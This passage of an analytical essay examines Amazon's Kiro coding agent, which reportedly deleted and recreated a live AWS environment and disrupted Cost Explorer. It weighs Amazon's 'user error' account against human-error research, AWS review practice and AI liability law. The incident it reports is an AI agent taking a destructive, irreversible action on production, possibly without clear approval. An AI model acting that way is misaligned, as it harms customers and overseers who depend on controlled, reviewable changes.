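Blaming AI can also excuse whoever deployed it carelessly. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book his flight and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. If Amazon had blamed Kiro alone, critics could reasonably have accused it of the same evasion. Wharton's objection to deploying such systems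 without extensive human oversight is also a criticism of people.

The permissions are useful for Amazon's customers to know about, because Kiro runs under whatever role they give it and AWS tells them they share responsibility for security. A customer who read only that "AI deleted production" might wait for a better model when restricting that role's permissions is more urgent.

These are good reasons for naming a human cause, but that human need not be the engineer. It could also be the person who defined the role, the manager who set the approval rules or the developers who designed Kiro's prompts. We can also accept these reasons and still say that the agent chose badly. A tribunal made Air Canada pay because its chatbot gave wrong information, and did not need to pretend that an employee had given it.

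A vendor also has some power over what counts as the user's mistake. In its guidance on the older method of matching trusted commands, AWS explains that Kiro did not analyse chains of commands, "putting full responsibility on you" to choose the trusted patterns carefully. AWS later made Kiro check each part of a chained command, so a slip that would have been "user error" under the older design became much harder to make.

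### "Human error" as a starting point

Safety researchers have studied this relation between design and error since the 1940s. Dekker's *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* describes how Paul Fitts and Jones studied mistakes by pilots in the Second World War. They reviewed 460 "pilot error" cases, according to O'Reilly's *The New View of Human Error*. After landing, pilots would raise the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps, because the two handles were next to each other and usually looked and felt the same. "Pilot error" was an accurate label, but it gave nobody a way to prevent the next accident, whereas knowing about the handles' shape and position did.

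In what Dekker calls the old view, systems are basically safe and unreliable people are the main threat to them. In the new view, an error is a symptom of trouble elsewhere, and investigators should start with it and ask why the action made sense to the person at the time. For the December incident, that means asking why a competent engineer would mistake a powerful role for a weak one. Part of the answer may be that a role's effective permissions are hard to look up.

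The psychologist James Reason called the older habit of concentrating on the individual the person approach. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, objected that it "isolates unsafe acts from their system context". *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* summarises Reason's alternative, the system approach. This approach assumes that people will make mistakes even in the best organisations, and looks at their working conditions and the defences that should stop a mistake or limit its effects.

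Amazon's explanation combines the person approach and the system approach. The term "user error" fits the person approach, which blames individuals, but Amazon's remedies, access controls and peer review, are the kind of defences Reason wanted investigators to examine. The remedies are therefore better than Amazon's description of the incident as user error.

The same research is also awkward for Amazon's critics. Blaming "AI error" can end an inquiry as prematurely as blaming "user error" if nobody asks what information the agent had about the environment and why it could delete it. Dekker also warns against moving the blame up to supervisors and stopping there. In his view, investigators construct causes more than they find them, because the chain of contributing factors has no natural end and somebody has to decide where to stop, as critics do when they stop at Amazon's management.

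Dekker and Reason disagree about whether anyone should ever be blamed. Dekker thinks it is "a complete illusion" that an organisation can punish people and learn from them at the same time, because frightened people hide bad news. His main example is the crash of ValuJet flight 592, which killed 110 people after oxygen generators caught fire in the hold. Prosecutors charged employees of a maintenance contractor who had not fitted safety caps to the generators. But the instructions required them to distinguish "expired" generators from "expended" ones, and no caps were available in Miami.

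Reason wanted a "just culture", in which people agree on where to draw the line between blameless and blameworthy actions. *No Blame No Gain?*, a paper on medicine, also proposes replacing the "no blame" culture with a culture of responsibility. Reason's position seems more workable than "no blame", since victims are entitled to some account of who failed them. By that standard, an engineer who sincerely relied on a limit that should have been there did little wrong, and considerably less than one who ignored AWS's written advice and trusted every command on a system they knew to be live.

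### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person working with an automated system can do the reverse, protecting the technology's reputation by taking the blame when they had limited control over the system's behaviour.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that should have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generators. The operators inferred the amount from another tank, which remained full, so they misjudged it. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage began the accident.

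Elish's account of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board, is closer to the Kiro dispute. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the automation handed control to the pilots, and they responded wrongly. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly as long as it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure after that could only be the pilot's.

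Amazon's remark that Kiro asks for authorisation by default can protect the product from blame in the same way. If an agent counts as performing correctly whenever it asks first or runs a command that the user has trusted, then every disaster that follows is a user error by definition, whether or not the agent proposed a sensible repair.

Elish's description would not fit the engineer in December if they had read and approved a clear proposal to delete a live environment. It fits much better if Kiro acted without asking or obscured what it was about to do, and the public evidence modestly supports that account.

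The Kiro dispute also differs from Elish's two cases, Three Mile Island and the Air France crash. The press focused on the operators in those cases, whereas most headlines in February 2026 blamed the AI, and Amazon had to argue that the user was at fault. Amazon also did not name the engineer, which spared them public disgrace, though colleagues may know who it was.

Elish expects operators to take the blame, as moral crumple zones, mostly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the cause. Operators did not take the blame for the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators traced the fault to its software, and by the time the press learned of the accidents, nearly two years after the first one, months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. Amazon had two months to investigate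 before the newspaper published, but readers had to guess at the cause.

### Amazon's own standard for explaining failures

Amazon's rules for internal reviews are close to the new view. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* tells customers that the process is not for assigning blame or punishing employees. The person who knows most about an incident often has the most to lose, so a company has to reward people for disclosing what happened. A former employee wrote in Minor Arcana's *COE* (2018) that the resulting documents leave out people's names.

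The process uses a technique called the five whys, in which reviewers ask why the problem happened, then why that answer was true, and so on. If they reach "human error", AWS advises them to "always ask why the human error was possible", since the answer may be a missing check. With the public facts about December, the exercise goes like this:

1. Why did Cost Explorer fail? According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro deleted and recreated its environment.
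2. Why did AWS allow that? The role's permissions were too broad.
3. Why were they too broad, and why did the engineer not know? Amazon has not said.
4. Why did no colleague stop the change? It did not need a second person's approval.
5. Why not? Amazon has not said.

In its February statement, Amazon gives the second answer as the cause. It leaves out the first and touches on the fourth only by listing peer review among the remedies. Yet in the same statement it praises the Correction of Error process as proof that it learns from failures.

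AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* warns against identifying only human error and providing no training or automation to prevent it. Amazon avoided this by introducing training and peer review. The document also warns against concentrating on assigning blame instead of understanding the root cause, because this creates fear and discourages people from speaking openly. Amazon's "user error" defence comes much closer to this second mistake.

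It would be unfair to expect a press statement to be as detailed as an internal review, and Amazon's reviewers may have asked all five questions and answered them well. But employees read press statements too. The engineer is probably the best witness to what Kiro proposed and how it asked, and the next engineer in that position now knows how the company may describe them in public.

Surfing Complexity's *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (2025) criticises the process itself, arguing that even its name encourages the wrong idea. Every large system contains undetected defects but works most of the time, so defects alone cannot explain why it fails on a given day. By the same reasoning, the overly broad role alone cannot explain the December failure. The post also warns that new restrictions can lead people to invent dangerous workarounds. This could happen with peer review if engineers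 have to wait hours for a colleague while a service is down.

### What the law would decide

Two recent laws deal with harm done by AI systems, though neither would have helped the customers who lost access to Cost Explorer in China. Suppose a small company runs a website that stores people's family photographs. Its engineer, using a role with overly broad permissions, asks Kiro to fix a fault, and Kiro deletes the only copy of the photographs.

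California's Assembly Bill 316 added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, about two weeks after the disruption. When a plaintiff claims that an AI system caused harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If a photograph's owner sued, neither the website nor AWS could defend itself by saying that Kiro had acted on its own.

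Amazon's defence is nearly the opposite of the one that California has banned. Amazon blames a person and clears the AI, which the section still allows. Defendants can present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the comparative fault of others. AWS could point to the website's broad role, and the website could point to Kiro's choice. The court would weigh the two, and the plaintiff would still have to prove the case. The committee that examined the bill knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the banned argument, so the ban may have less effect in practice than it seems.

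Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive's recitals, or explanatory notes, make clear that software counts as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. The directive applies to products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026, and earlier products remain under the previous rules. Kiro has been available since 2025, so lawyers might dispute whether a later version counts as a new product.

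A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and a court must consider its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. AWS could cite its warnings about production systems, but the photograph's owner could reply that busy engineers predictably give agents too much access.

If the court found Kiro defective, the "user error" defence would help AWS little. A manufacturer's liability to an injured person is not reduced when a third party, here the website's engineer, also contributed to the damage. It can be reduced only if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault. AWS might still try to recover part of the compensation from the website under national law.

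The directive also addresses the lack of evidence that has kept the December dispute open. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's logs and the engineer's prompt. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut the presumption.

But the directive protects only natural persons. It covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used purely for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. The owner of the photographs could probably claim, unless they could be restored from a backup at no cost. The website could not claim for lost business, and neither could a company that lost its production database or could not see its AWS bill.

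| If an agent did similar harm | California's AB 316 | The EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent's maker say that it acted autonomously? | No | That would not excuse a defect |
| Can the maker blame another company's broad role? | Yes, as evidence on causation or comparative fault | It can dispute the defect, but cannot reduce what it owes the injured person |
| Can a business claim for lost service or data? | Only if some other law or a contract allows it | No, though other national laws may allow it |
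| Must the court decide whether the agent chose badly? | Only if the claim or the defence depends on it | Only as part of deciding whether the product was defective |

Most of Kiro's customers are probably developers and companies, so contracts will often matter more to them than either law. Baker Botts advises organisations that use other companies' AI tools to check how their contracts divide the risk, including any limits on what the vendor must pay. If a business loses its own production database, those limits may determine who bears the cost before any court considers whose error it was.
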